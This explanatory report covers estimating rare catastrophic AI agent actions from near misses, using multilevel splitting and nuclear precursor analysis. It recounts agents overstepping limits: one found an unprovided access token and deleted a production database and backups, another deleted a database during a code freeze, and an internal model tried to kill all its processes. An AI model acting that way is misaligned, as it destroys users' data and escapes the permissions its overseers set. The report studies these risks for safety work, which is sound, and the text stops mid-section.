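# Estimating the Probability of Catastrophic AI Actions from Near Misses and Precursor Behaviours

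## What is a near miss, and why not simply count catastrophes?

A near miss is an event that almost caused serious harm. AI safety researchers study near misses by AI agents, which are language models that use tools to run code, edit files and call other companies' services. The researchers want to know how likely an agent is to take a catastrophic action, but such actions are too rare for them to estimate this by counting cases. Milder, more common behaviours may provide evidence about that probability. How much evidence they provide is harder to determine and depends on exactly what the probability refers to.

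### An agent that deletes a database

On 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small software company, along with its backups. (A production database is the live one, which customers depend on.) The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, and it deleted the data with a single call to the company's cloud provider, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, which relies on the account of PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane. The agent had encountered a credential mismatch in the staging environment, a copy of the system kept for testing. It then searched the codebase and found an access token in a separate file, according to Gizmochina. The token had broad permissions, as SC Media's *AI coding agent deletes production database in seconds* notes, and the provider accepted the deletion. The outage lasted 30 hours,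 according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026).

This happens in five stages: the credentials fail, the agent looks for others, finds a powerful token, and sends a delete command, and the provider carries it out.

A *run* is one sequence of an AI system's outputs and actions on a task, from the first instruction to the end. Many papers call it a trajectory. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) also includes the environment's replies in the sequence, since each reply influences what the model does next.

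The *target event* is the catastrophic action whose probability we want to estimate, defined precisely enough that someone can recognise it in a record. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) gives the deletion of a production database as one example, and treats any such event as a yes-or-no test on a finished run. For the running example, the test could require that the provider's log shows a successful deletion of a production database, that the agent's session sent the command, and that no person had approved it. The deletion has to be successful because a definition that required only sending the command would describe a different and more frequent event.

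A *precursor* is an observable behaviour B after which the target event is thought to be more likely than usual: P(target | B) > P(target). Searching the codebase for credentials the agent was not given is a plausible example. The PocketOS case cannot settle whether it is one, because it shows only that a search preceded one deletion, and the estimate requires the share of credential searches that end in a deletion. Agents may search for tokens thousands of times a day just to fix configuration files, without deleting anything.

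A *near miss* is a precursor that came close to the target event but stopped short of it, for whatever reason. The agent may have asked its user first, its token may have lacked the permission, or a person may have closed the session in time. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a clear example. A model working inside the company found that its shell commands were hanging, so it issued a command that would have killed every process it had permission to kill on that machine. OpenAI rated the incident as low in severity, although the command failed to run only because the machine was slow and the command timed out.

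### Counting, and what a count of zero allows

Two public cases of deleted databases are not enough to calculate how often agents fail. In the earlier one, in July 2025, an agent from the company Replit deleted a live database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change anything. Fortune (2025) reported that the database held data on more than 1,200 executives. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collects 487 records of public events involving AI agents, but warns against computing failure rates from them because nobody knows how many runs went by without incident. The records are also selective, because people tend to report failures that cause harm. Of the 92 records in which an agent failed without any attacker provoking it, 87 involved real harm, so they include almost no near misses of this kind.

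The alternative is *direct sampling*, also called naive Monte Carlo, in which testers run the system many times and count the target events. They then know how many runs there were, but they usually observe no target events.

Suppose each run independently has the same probability p of producing the target event. The probability of seeing no events in n runs is then (1 − p)^n, and the 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this probability equals 0.05. For small p, (1 − p)^n is close to e^(−pn), and setting this equal to 0.05 gives pn = ln 20, or about 3. So if n runs produce no events, the upper bound on p is about 3/n. After a thousand such runs, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%. After ten million, it could still be as high as 3 in ten million, or 300 events per billion runs.

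Whether 300 in a billion is low enough depends on the number of runs. OpenAI put its weekly users at 1.2 billion in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), though most of them presumably chat more than they delegate tasks. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reports that its agent, Codex, had more than 5 million weekly users in June 2026. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that more than a tenth of Codex users manage three or more agents at once at some point each week. Even at one run per user per week, 5 million users make 260 million runs a year. The bound from ten million clean tests would still allow this one product to delete 78 databases a year.

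Testing on a larger scale soon becomes impractical. Lowering the bound to one in a billion takes three billion clean runs. The 60,000 coding runs that Bjarnason and colleagues collected used 25.58 billion tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), or about 426,000 tokens a run. Three billion runs of that length would use more than a quadrillion tokens and would still give only an upper bound. An actual estimate needs events. If an event has probability p per run, seeing it once takes about 1/p runs on average, and estimating p with a standard error of 10% of its value takes roughly a hundred events, or 100/p runs. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that typical evaluations use only hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models receive billions a day.

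The 3/n rule can also understate the risk, because it assumes that the test tasks resemble real use and that the review of the records catches every target event. If the review catches only half of them, the bound doubles to 6/n.

### Per response, per run, per campaign, per year

A probability such as "one in ten million" means little without a unit. It can refer to one response or action of the model, a whole run, a campaign in which someone (or the agent itself) tries the same thing repeatedly, or a year of deployment. If the smaller units are independent and each has probability p, the chance of at least one event in n of them is 1 − (1 − p)^n, which is close to np when np is small. The table starts from an invented probability of one in a billion per response and works up to larger units.

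| Unit | Made up of | Chance of at least one event |
|---|---|---|
| Response | – | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| Run | 100 responses | about 1 in 10,000,000 |
| Campaign | 50 runs | about 1 in 200,000 |
| Year of deployment | 260 million runs | practically certain; 26 events expected |

All four rows describe the same system, so a developer who quotes the top row and a critic who quotes the bottom one do not disagree. In practice, the conversion is often impossible because evaluators do not agree on what to count. In *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, Bouke (2026) audited 102 safety evaluations of agents and found seventeen different units for an attempt, including a single tool call and a minute of elapsed time.

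The formula also depends heavily on the assumption that tries are independent. This can be checked with data from Bjarnason and colleagues, who ran coding agents ten times on each of 500 software tasks. One agent solved 34.4% of tasks on a single try. If its tries were independent at that rate, it would succeed at least once in five tries on 88% of tasks, but it did so on only 52.9%. It would succeed on all five tries on about 0.5% of tasks, but it did so on 15.5%. Both gaps arise because the agent solves some tasks nearly always and others nearly never, so further tries at the hardest tasks add almost nothing.

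The same thing can happen with dangerous behaviour. Suppose the average probability is one in a million per run. If every task carries that risk, a thousand tries at one task produce the event with a probability of about one in a thousand. If instead one task in a million produces it every time and the rest never do, the probability is still one in a million after a thousand tries at a randomly chosen task. Jones and colleagues therefore give each query its own probability p_i and compute the total risk as 1 minus the product of all the (1 − p_i). This still assumes that the individual outputs are independent.

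Attempts can also influence one another. An agent that remembers why its last attempt failed may do better on the next, and then the simple formula understates the risk. The formula can also overstate the risk, because the agent may finish its task properly and end the run early. Bouke works through a case in which each attempt has a 10% chance of an action outside the permitted scope and a 10% chance of legitimate completion, and either one ends the run. Over ten attempts, the probability of an out-of-scope action is 0.446, while the simple formula, which ignores completion, gives 0.65.

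For N agents running side by side, each with the same probability F of causing the event, Bouke gives limits that hold under any dependence between the agents. The chance that at least one of them causes the event lies between F and NF (or 1, if NF is larger). If F is one in ten million and there are a million agents, the chance is between one in ten million and one in ten. Independence gives 9.5%, close to the top of the range. Dependence can lower this chance, but the expected number of events is still NF, so the events must then come in clusters. For example, there might be years with no deleted database, then hundreds in a week after a faulty update. A long clean record is much weaker evidence when events cluster like this, and the 3/n rule no longer holds. This report later discusses hidden conditions that make many runs fail together, which it calls common causes.

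### Where the chance comes from

Chance enters a run at three places. It decides which task arrives, what the model samples, and how the environment responds. For the database the three combine as follows, with a sum over all tasks:

P(deletion) = Σ P(task) × P(delete command | task) × P(command takes effect | task, command)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one task in 10,000 combines failing credentials with a powerful token within reach, and that other tasks carry no risk. The agent sends the delete command in one in 1,000 runs of these dangerous tasks, and the provider carries out half of those commands. The probability of a deletion is then 5 in 100 million over all tasks, but 5 in 10,000 over the dangerous ones. Both are correct estimates of how likely the agent is to delete a database, though they differ by a factor of 10,000.

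Researchers choose different versions of the question. In *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, the Alignment Research Center, a research non-profit, lets the input vary and asks for the probability that a catastrophe detector fires on a model's output when the input is drawn from a given distribution. Yang and colleagues hold the input fixed and ask how often the model's sampling leads to the event. The difference is small mathematically because, as Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center notes in the talk *Low probability estimation* (2025), the model's random draws can be treated as extra random digits attached to the input. But it is large in practice, because the mix of inputs can change quickly while the model stays the same. Hilton's main reason to care about tiny probabilities is that they can rise a great deal when the inputs shift.

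It is hard to make a model's output fully repeatable. In theory, the output is fixed when developers set the model's temperature, which controls how readily it picks tokens other than the most likely one, to zero. Bjarnason and colleagues did this, and one agent's score still ranged from 19.8% to 25.2% across ten repetitions, partly because rounding and the batching of requests vary between computations. Runs on the same task often diverged within the first few per cent of their tokens, and small early differences grew into different strategies.

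The environment also adds variation. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) lists delays, rate limits and unstable responses from outside services, and the kill command that timed out at OpenAI is another example. For rare harms, though, the most important part of the environment is whether it permits the action. Bouke writes the probability of harm on each occasion as the probability that the agent tries times the probability that the try takes effect, and cites an evaluation in which 23 of 25 runs attempted a prohibited action and only 3 carried it out. Counting only harms would give a rate of 12%, but the agent tried in 92% of runs, and looser permissions could turn most of those attempts into harm without any change in the model. Bouke points out that incident reports can't be used to separate the two probabilities, because a report written after the harm describes the attempt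 that worked and leaves out the blocked ones.

### Runs that can restart and runs that happened once

When an agent in a simulation finds the powerful token, the tester can save the conversation, the files and the state of the simulated cloud provider, then restart from that point a thousand times. Each restart keeps the history fixed but samples the model's outputs and the environment's responses again. If the agent sends the delete command in 30 of the restarts, the chance that it does so from that state is about 3%. The tester can estimate this without waiting for a thousand agents to find a token by themselves. Multilevel splitting, which builds a very small probability out of larger ones, relies on these restarts.

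A log from real use records only one continuation of each run. If an agent found the token and then asked its user what to do, that single record cannot show whether it would have asked in 999 cases out of 1,000 or whether this was a lucky draw. An analyst can pool runs instead. If 400 logged runs reached a powerful token and 6 went on to send a delete command, the average is 1.5%. But those runs were 400 different situations. Some may have been harmless, and a few may have been close to certain disaster. Where a person stepped in, the log does not show how the run would have ended otherwise.

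Replaying a logged run in a reconstructed environment lies somewhere in between. OpenAI did this with a small set of internal sessions in which its model had misbehaved, and cautions that a replay may not repeat the misaligned action, because of randomness and because the reconstruction is imperfect. The randomness is acceptable here, since the purpose of a restart is to sample new outcomes from the same state. The imperfect reconstruction is a more serious problem, because the replay may begin from a state that never quite existed, and a model may behave differently if it notices. Applying a probability measured in prepared states to real ones therefore requires a *transport assumption*, that the measured probability also holds, or is an upper limit, in real use. Estimates from logs don't require this assumption for the traffic the logs cover, since the tasks, permissions and users are real,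 but they do require assuming that runs which reached the same stage are similar enough to stand in for restarts of each other.

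## How does multilevel splitting estimate a rare event from intermediate thresholds?

Multilevel splitting is a simulation method for estimating a very small probability as a product of larger ones. Testers choose intermediate thresholds, called *levels*, between the start of a run and the target event, and measure how often runs get from each level to the next. When a run reaches a new level, they copy it and let the copies continue separately, so most of the computing time goes to runs that are already partway to the target event.

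The idea of multilevel splitting came from John von Neumann at Los Alamos, according to *Computing non-equilibrium trajectories by a deep learning approach* (2022). Herman Kahn and Theodore Harris published an early account in 1951, in a study of how particles pass through barriers. Researchers have since applied the method to molecules, queues and the climate.

### The product of transition probabilities

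The levels must be nested, which means that every run that reaches level 2 has also reached level 1, and every run that produces the target event has reached all of them. For K nested levels,

P(target) = P(L1) × P(L2 | L1) × … × P(target | LK)

Every factor after the first is a *transition probability*, the chance that a run reaches the next level given that it has reached the current one. Because the levels are nested, the definition of conditional probability gives P(L2 | L1) = P(L2)/P(L1), and likewise for the later factors, so everything in the product cancels except P(target).

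The identity holds whether or not the steps are independent, but testers must measure each factor on runs that reached the earlier level in the ordinary way, with their histories intact.

The deletion of a production database, described above, has four levels and five factors. The agent's credentials fail (L1), it searches for others (L2), it finds a powerful token (L3), it sends a delete command (L4), and the provider carries the command out (the target event). To decide which level a run has reached, testers need a *score*, a number meant to measure how close a partial run is to the target event. Here the score could be the furthest stage reached. Other fields call the score an importance function or a reaction coordinate.

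### The algorithm

In its simplest form the procedure has five steps.

1. Start N runs from the beginning, and follow each until it reaches L1 or ends.
2. Record the fraction that reached L1. Save the complete state of each of these runs at the moment it got there, and discard the others.
3. Draw N times at random from the saved states, allowing repeats, and continue each copy with fresh randomness until it reaches L2 or ends.
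4. Do the same for each later level, up to the target event.
5. Multiply the recorded fractions.

The complete state is everything needed to restart a run. The score alone is not enough, because two runs with the same score can have very different chances of reaching the rare event.

Suppose that all five factors for the database are really 0.1, so that the probability of a deletion is 1 in 100,000, and that the testers use 1,000 runs at each stage. One invented set of results might look like this:

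| Stage | Runs started | Runs that reached it | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials fail | 1,000 | 104 | 0.104 |
| Agent searches for others | 1,000 | 97 | 0.0101 |
| Finds a powerful token | 1,000 | 88 | 0.000888 |
| Sends a delete command | 1,000 | 109 | 0.0000968 |
| Provider carries it out | 1,000 | 101 | 0.00000977 |

The 5,000 partial runs give an estimate of 0.98 in 100,000. With 5,000 complete runs and no splitting, the testers would have had a 95% chance of seeing no deletion.

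### How precise the estimate is

A fraction p measured on N independent runs has variance p(1 − p)/N. Dividing by p² gives its relative variance, (1 − p)/(Np), which is 0.9/100 = 0.009 for each stage in the example. The relative variance of a product of independent estimates is approximately the sum of their relative variances, so the five stages give 0.045. The relative error is the square root of that, about 21%.

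*Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (Guyader, 2016) gives the same formula for direct sampling, with the whole probability in place of p. Testers using direct sampling would need about 2.2 million complete runs to bring the relative variance down to 0.045 for an event with probability 1 in 100,000. Splitting's advantage grows as the event becomes rarer. For a probability of one in a billion, nine stages, each with probability 0.1, give a relative error of 28% with 9,000 partial runs, while direct sampling would need about 12 billion runs to match it.

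The relative error also depends on the number of stages. If the testers estimate a probability of 1 in 100,000 using only two stages, each with a probability of about 0.003, a thousand runs per stage give a relative error of 79%. Ten stages, each with a probability of about 0.32, reduce the error to 15% but take twice as many partial runs as five stages.

All these figures assume that the fractions are independent, but in practice copies share a history. If the testers happen to save an unusually promising state at level 2, many of the runs at levels 3 and 4 will descend from it. In one simulation in *Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms* (Bréhier, Gazeau and colleagues, 2015), all 20 final runs descended from two of the original ones. The formula understates the error when runs share ancestors in this way, so researchers usually repeat the whole procedure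 many times and measure how much the estimates vary.

### Fixed and adaptive levels

An older version of the method lets the number of runs vary instead of holding it at N. Each run that reaches a level splits into a set number of copies, which share its weight equally. If a run splits into ten, each copy gets a tenth of its weight. The estimate is the total weight that arrives at the target event. *Multilevel Splitting for Estimating Rare Event Probabilities* (Glasserman, Heidelberger and colleagues, 1999) found that, for the class of models studied, the number of copies should keep the expected number of runs reaching each level roughly constant. With a transition probability of 0.1, that means ten copies. With five copies, the number of runs halves at each level and soon none are left, and with twenty it doubles.

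Testers must know the transition probabilities roughly in advance to place such levels well, and often they don't. Cérou and Guyader (2007), in *Adaptive particle techniques and rare event estimation*, therefore proposed using the runs to set the levels. In adaptive multilevel splitting, testers let all N runs finish, then sort them by the highest score each attained. They discard the lowest k runs and set the new level at the highest score among those discarded. They replace each discarded run with a copy of a surviving one up to the point where it first passed the level, and simulate a new ending from there. They multiply the estimate by the fraction that survived, and repeat until the level passes a preset maximum. Discarding nine runs in ten gives transition probabilities of 0.1 without any prior knowledge.

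At the other extreme, testers can discard one run at a time. Cérou, Delyon and colleagues proved in *On the Asymptotic Normality of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2018) that this version replaces about N × ln(1/P) runs before it finishes. For N = 1,000 and a probability P of 1 in 100,000, that is about 11,500 replacements. With the best possible score, the relative variance is ln(1/P)/N, or 0.0115, so the relative error is about 11%.

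### Subset simulation, and neural networks for images

Some systems have no partial run to continue. An image classifier, for example, produces a label in one pass, and the only randomness is in which picture it receives, so running it again on a copy of the same picture gives the same label.

*Subset simulation*, which the engineers Siu-Kui Au and James Beck introduced in 2001 to estimate how often structures fail, deals with this by altering the copies slightly. It uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, which samples from a distribution by making a long series of small random changes. Starting from an input that scored above the current level, the algorithm proposes a small change. If the new input scores below the level, the algorithm keeps the old one. Otherwise it accepts the change with a probability chosen so that, in the long run, the inputs follow the original distribution restricted to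 those above the level. After enough steps, the copies have spread out and no longer depend on where they started.

*A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) used multilevel splitting to estimate how often small random disturbances make a neural network fail. For images, the score was the margin by which the best wrong label beat the right one, so a score of zero or more meant a mistake. The network's own outputs therefore provided a finely graded score for every image. Anyone applying splitting to a language model's runs has to construct such a score, and attempts to do this with jailbreaks are covered in a later section.

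The first test used a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide, with 500 properties that other methods could check exactly. For 172 of these properties, some inputs caused a violation. Direct sampling with ten billion inputs found no violation for 8 of the rarest, while splitting found violations for all 172. Splitting kept 10,000 inputs at each level and applied 1,000 small changes to each. A typical run took about three seconds, compared with three minutes for direct sampling. The two methods agreed where violations were common enough for direct sampling to work. They also agreed for an image network with about two million parameters, where splitting took 5 to 15 minutes per estimate and direct sampling took about an hour.

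If a failure is impossible, the levels keep approaching zero without reaching it, so Webb and colleagues stopped the procedure once the estimate fell below a chosen minimum, e^(−250) in one experiment. They caution that the method suits failures that happen by chance. Splitting may miss a rare bad input that an adversary could find by searching.

### The ideal score

All versions of the method depend on the score. The ideal score of a state is the probability that a run now in that state will eventually reach the target event, which chemists call the committor. A state in which an agent has found a powerful token might have an ideal score of 0.3 if the provider deletes databases without confirmation, and 0.001 if a person must approve the deletion.

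Cérou and colleagues proved that this score gives the lowest possible variance for the version that discards one run at a time. With this score, every state at a level has the same chance of reaching the target event, so it makes no difference which ones the algorithm copies. The estimate depends heavily on that choice when a level mixes states with high and low chances.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1 run in 10 finds some credential, that 1 credential in 100 is a token powerful enough to delete the database, and that an agent holding such a token deletes the database half the time. The probability of a deletion is then 5 in 10,000. Testers who use "found a credential" as their only level start 1,000 runs and save about 100 states, of which on average one involves a powerful token. If they repeated the whole procedure many times, 37% of the repetitions would save no state with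 a powerful token and give an estimate of zero. Copying each saved state ten times doesn't help much, because copies of a harmless state are also harmless. The relative error is about 105%, whereas the formula for independent stages would give 46%. Direct sampling with 2,000 complete runs would have an error of about 100%, so adding the level doesn't improve precision.

Testers don't know the ideal score in advance because, according to *Coupling rare event algorithms with data-based learned committor functions* (2021), its value at the start of a run is the probability they want to estimate. Researchers therefore approximate it. In *Approximating committor functions*, Pigeon, Stoltz and Lelièvre (2026) run adaptive splitting with a rough score, train a neural network on the resulting runs to predict the committor, use that prediction as the next score, and repeat. To begin, they need only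 a definition of the start and end states. A later section discusses why data on rare events may be too sparse for this method.

### How a poor score can make splitting worse than direct sampling

Cérou and colleagues showed that, for the version that discards one run at a time, even the worst score gives at most about twice the variance of direct sampling with the same N when N is large, although the copies take extra computing time. By contrast, importance sampling, which alters the system to make the event common and then reweights the results, can have infinite variance when badly designed.

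When each run splits into a fixed number of copies, the main danger is that the number of runs grows too quickly. Suppose testers make ten copies at each level because they believe the transition probability is 0.1, when it is really 0.5. The number of runs then grows fivefold at every level, so a single starting run becomes about 3,000 after five levels and nearly 10 million after ten.

Dean and Dupuis (2007), in *Splitting for Rare Event Simulation*, worked out when the number of runs grows exponentially. They consider problems in which the event becomes exponentially rarer as some size n grows, such as the length of a queue. The chance of getting from a state x to a state y is then roughly e^(−nJ(x,y)), where J measures how unlikely the passage is. Copying multiplies the runs by roughly e^(nC(x,y)), where C depends on how many levels lie between x and y and how many copies the algorithm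 makes at each. The expected number of copies arriving at y is the product, e^(n(C − J)). The number of runs therefore grows exponentially with n exactly when C is greater than J for some pair of states on the way. A single region where progress is easier than the score implies is enough to ruin the simulation.

Their example has two queues, and customers who leave the first join the second. The target event is that both queues become longer than n before both are empty. Earlier researchers had used the length of the shorter queue as the score, since both have to be long, and found that it performed very badly. Under this score, a state with a very long first queue and an empty second one counts as no progress, although the hard part may already be over. The first queue then feeds the second, which is much more likely to grow than the score implies, and the algorithm makes copies at every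 threshold along the way.

Dean and Dupuis replaced this with a weighted sum of the two lengths. For n = 30, they estimated a probability of 2.66 in 10²³, close to the true value of 2.64 in 10²³, using 20,000 repetitions and about eleven minutes of computing. They also found it worthwhile to make slightly fewer copies than the theory allows. In a related problem with a single shared buffer, scaling the score down by 7% reduced the largest number of simultaneous runs from 8,369 to 632 and the computing time from 95 seconds to 11. The standard error rose by 60%.

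### When the estimate is right on average

An estimate is *unbiased* if its average over many repetitions of the whole procedure equals the true probability. Splitting can give unbiased estimates even with a poor score, but the conditions for this differ between versions of the method.

Dean and Dupuis proved that, with fixed levels and weighted copies, the estimate is unbiased if and only if the weights of the copies made at each split add up, on average, to the weight of the parent.

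Bréhier, Gazeau and colleagues proved the same for adaptive levels, with any score, any number of runs and any number discarded at each iteration, when the system moves in discrete steps, as an agent does. But if several runs tie at the score the algorithm uses as the new level, it must discard all of them, and each copy must branch from a point strictly above that level. When the researchers deliberately broke these rules in a simple test, their estimate of a probability of 1.2 in 10 billion was almost 100 times too low. Ties should be common with agents, since a score such as "number of stages completed" takes only a few values.

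Subset simulation is unbiased only in an ideal form, where the algorithm can draw independent samples above each level. Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset (2014) proved that this form is unbiased in *Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms in an idealized case*. Making a finite number of small changes to existing samples only approximates independent sampling. Webb and colleagues found some bias, which grew with the fraction of inputs they kept at each level and, in some settings, also depended on the number of changes.

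The whole target event must also lie above the last level, so that a run counts even if it arrives by an unexpected path. This condition is easy to violate when the levels are stages in a story. Suppose an agent's own credentials already allow it to delete the database, and it does so without searching for anything. This is a *bypass*, a route to the target event that skips one or more of the chosen levels. If the five-stage route has a probability of 1 in 100,000 and the bypass has a probability of 1 in 10,000, the total is 11 in 100,000. Testers who accept only runs that passed through the stages in order will get about 1 in 100,000 however many runs they use. They can fix this by giving the highest score to any run that produces the target event, so that it counts as having reached every level. The levels are then nested again, and the product identity holds exactly.

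The estimate is now right on average, but most repetitions will still give one that is too low. With 1,000 runs at the start, about nine repetitions in ten contain no bypass and give an estimate of about 1 in 100,000. The tenth contains one bypass and gives about 1 in 1,000. Testers who repeat the procedure five times could easily get five low estimates that agree, and conclude that they have a precise answer.

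Researchers call this *apparent bias*, and Bréhier, Gazeau and colleagues measured it in a simulated particle that could travel from one valley to another by an upper or a lower route. The total probability was roughly 6 in 100 billion, and the upper route accounted for about three-quarters of it. When the score measured only how far the particle had moved to the right, 99% of the successful repetitions found only the lower route, and their average estimate was less than a third of the true value. In a few repetitions in every ten thousand, all the successful runs took the upper route, and the average estimate was nearly 8,000 times higher than in the lower-route repetitions. The 100 largest estimates, out of six million repetitions, contributed about three-quarters of the overall average. When the score was instead the distance from the starting point, about half of the successful repetitions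 found the upper route.

They therefore recommend estimating the same probability with several different scores and adding repetitions until the confidence intervals overlap. Since every correctly built score gives the right answer on average, persistent disagreement means some of the estimates have not converged. Agreement is weaker evidence of convergence, because all the scores may make the same route to the event unlikely to be sampled. In the hardest version of their problem, six million repetitions were not enough to make the intervals overlap.

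## How have nuclear power, aviation and road safety used near misses?

Nuclear regulators and road-safety researchers both need to know how likely a near miss was to become an accident. The regulators calculate this from a model of the plant, while the road-safety researchers extrapolate from how close the near-collisions came. They can't restart a reactor from the moment a valve sticks or replay a near-collision, whereas multilevel splitting restarts copies of a run to measure the chance of getting from one level to the next.

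### The nuclear precursor programme

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has run its Accident Sequence Precursor programme since 1979. US plants must report any failure of a safety function, and the programme's analysts search these reports for events that could have led to core damage, in which the reactor's fuel overheats and begins to fail.

Their main tool is the event tree. A tree starts with a disturbance, such as the loss of the pumps that feed water to the steam generators. It then branches on whether each safety function works, such as reactor shutdown, backup feedwater, or emergency injection to replace lost coolant. Each path ends in a safe state or in core damage. *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* (Sattison, 2004) explains that the first trees covered only four kinds of disturbance and came in two standard sets, one for each type of US reactor. From the 1994 analyses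 on, the programme used 75 plant-specific models.

To find the failure probability at a branch, the early analysts divided the number of recorded failures by the estimated number of times the equipment had to work, including during tests. They could then put an observed event into the tree:

1. They start from the disturbance that occurred.
2. They mark the functions that failed as failed, with an allowance for the chance that operators could have restored them.
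3. They give the functions that worked their usual failure probabilities, because those functions could have failed too.
4. They multiply the probabilities along each path to core damage, and add up the paths.

The result is the *conditional core damage probability*, the chance of core damage given what had already gone wrong.

When a plant discovers broken equipment but no disturbance has occurred, analysts calculate how much the fault raised the chance of core damage while it lasted. Suppose a backup generator was broken for three months at a plant that loses outside power once in 25 years on average. The chance of losing power during those three months was about 1 in 100. If the broken generator raised the chance of core damage after a power loss from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, it raised the overall chance of core damage during those months by 0.01 × (0.001 − 0.00001), or about 1 in 100,000.

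The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) defines a precursor as an event for which either probability is at least one in a million, and a "significant" precursor as one for which it is at least one in a thousand. A disturbance must also be at least as dangerous as a permanent loss of the plant's normal feedwater or of the condenser that removes its heat, so a plant's threshold for disturbances can be higher than one in a million. In March 2024 a transformer fire shut down the Waterford plant in Louisiana. The conditional probability was 6 in a million, but Waterford's threshold was 18 in a million, so the fire didn't count as a precursor.

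### Davis-Besse, 1977

On 24 September 1977 the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio was six months old and running at 9% power. The NRC's *Half-trip of SFRCS Causes RCS Pressure Rise at Davis-Besse 1* describes how a false signal closed a feedwater valve, cutting off the water supply to one steam generator. With less heat leaving the reactor, the pressure rose, and a relief valve opened and closed nine times before sticking open and letting coolant escape. The operator shut the reactor down by hand, and within six minutes the coolant was at its boiling point. The water level in the pressurizer, the tank that controls the reactor's pressure, rose to its maximum. About 25 minutes later the operator realised the relief valve was open and closed a second valve, the block valve, to stop the leak.

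The event tree for this incident branches on whether the reactor shuts down, the backup feedwater works, the relief valve opens and closes, replacement coolant is supplied, and the operator closes the block valve. The NRC puts the conditional core damage probability at 1 in 1,000, so the incident only just qualifies as significant. To use invented numbers, such a figure could arise if operators fail to close the block valve in time in 1 case out of 10, emergency injection fails in 1 case out of 100, and core damage requires both failures (0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001).

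Eighteen months later, on 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island Unit 2 in Pennsylvania. The reactor was nearly identical to the earlier one, as Devanney notes in *A Little Background*, but it was close to full power. The pressurizer level rose again, and the operators thought the system held too much water. They cut back the emergency injection and left the block valve open for more than two hours, and part of the core melted.

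In the invented calculation, the two failures were independent. At Three Mile Island they had a common cause, because the same misreading led the operators to leave the leak open and to reduce the injection. If operators who overlook the leak also reduce the injection half the time, the probability of core damage is 0.1 × 0.5, or 1 in 20, which is fifty times the original figure. An analyst with reliable data on every pump and valve could still miss this common cause.

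The precursor programme began a few months after Three Mile Island, so its analysts already knew about that accident when they studied Davis-Besse. The Reactor Safety Study, the main American risk model of 1975, had not considered systems like the one that sent the false signal.

A precursor can also be serious when nothing dramatic happens. In December 1977, operators testing the emergency feedwater pumps at Davis-Besse found that neither worked properly. The reactor did not need the pumps at the time, but the NRC puts the probability of core damage at 3 in 100, thirty times that of the September incident.

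### What the programme's totals have shown

Minarick and Kukielka (1982), in *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents*, went through about 19,400 reports from 1969 to 1979. They reviewed 529 in detail and identified 169 precursors, 52 of them significant. From these they estimated between 1.7 and 4.5 cases of severe core damage per thousand reactor-years, where a reactor-year is one reactor operating for a year. According to a later NRC document, this high figure made their report controversial.

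Analysts estimate the rate of core damage by adding up the conditional probabilities of core damage for the observed precursors and dividing by the number of reactor-years. *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power* (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018) explains why this works. If a kind of disturbance occurs with probability P(C) and leads to core damage with probability P(D | C), it adds P(C) × P(D | C) to the expected number of accidents. The observed precursors stand in for P(C), so analysts only need to add up P(D | C). This resembles splitting with a single level, except that P(D | C) comes from a model of the plant.

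A few events can dominate such a sum. Three Mile Island accounts for about half of the 1982 estimate because the analysts gave it a probability of 1, since core damage did occur. Wheatley and colleagues object that this gives it too much weight, because the same circumstances would not lead to core damage every time. Two other large contributions came from Browns Ferry in Alabama, where an engineer checking for air leaks with a candle started a fire in 1975, and Rancho Seco in California, where instruments failed in 1978. The NRC now puts the probability of core damage in these two events at 0.4 and 0.3. According to the preface to the 1982 report, the overall estimate could be two or three times too low, or 10 to 100 times too high.

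Analysts found 58 more precursors in 1980 and 1981, at least as many per year as before, but their estimated rate of core damage fell to 0.16 per thousand reactor-years. Sattison gives a rate of 2.3 for 1969–1979, about fourteen times as high. Without Three Mile Island, the earlier rate is still about seven times as high. A count of precursors would not have shown this improvement, because the new ones were less dangerous on average. However, Sattison warns against inferring long-term trends from the programme's results, because its selection rules and models changed repeatedly.

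More recent totals are much lower. Hunter's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) counts 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, the fewest in any ten-year period of the programme. Two of them account for about 65% of the total risk, so on average each contributed nearly seventy times as much risk as each of the other 72. The most recent event on the NRC's 2024 list of significant precursors happened in 2002, when the Davis-Besse plant had severe damage to its reactor vessel lid, along with other faults.

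There are too few accidents to check these estimates closely. Wheatley and colleagues count five cases of core damage at commercial plants in about 15,000 reactor-years worldwide, or 0.33 per thousand, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.1 to 1. Their analysis of US precursors suggests that the American rate has fallen below 0.1 per thousand. They also report that, even after decades of work, the NRC's models failed to capture 30% of US precursors between 2000 and 2010.

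### Extrapolating from near-collisions to crashes

Near-collisions happen often on roads, and researchers can measure how close each one came to a crash. A common measure is *post-encroachment time*, the time between one vehicle leaving a spot and another arriving at it, which is zero in a crash.

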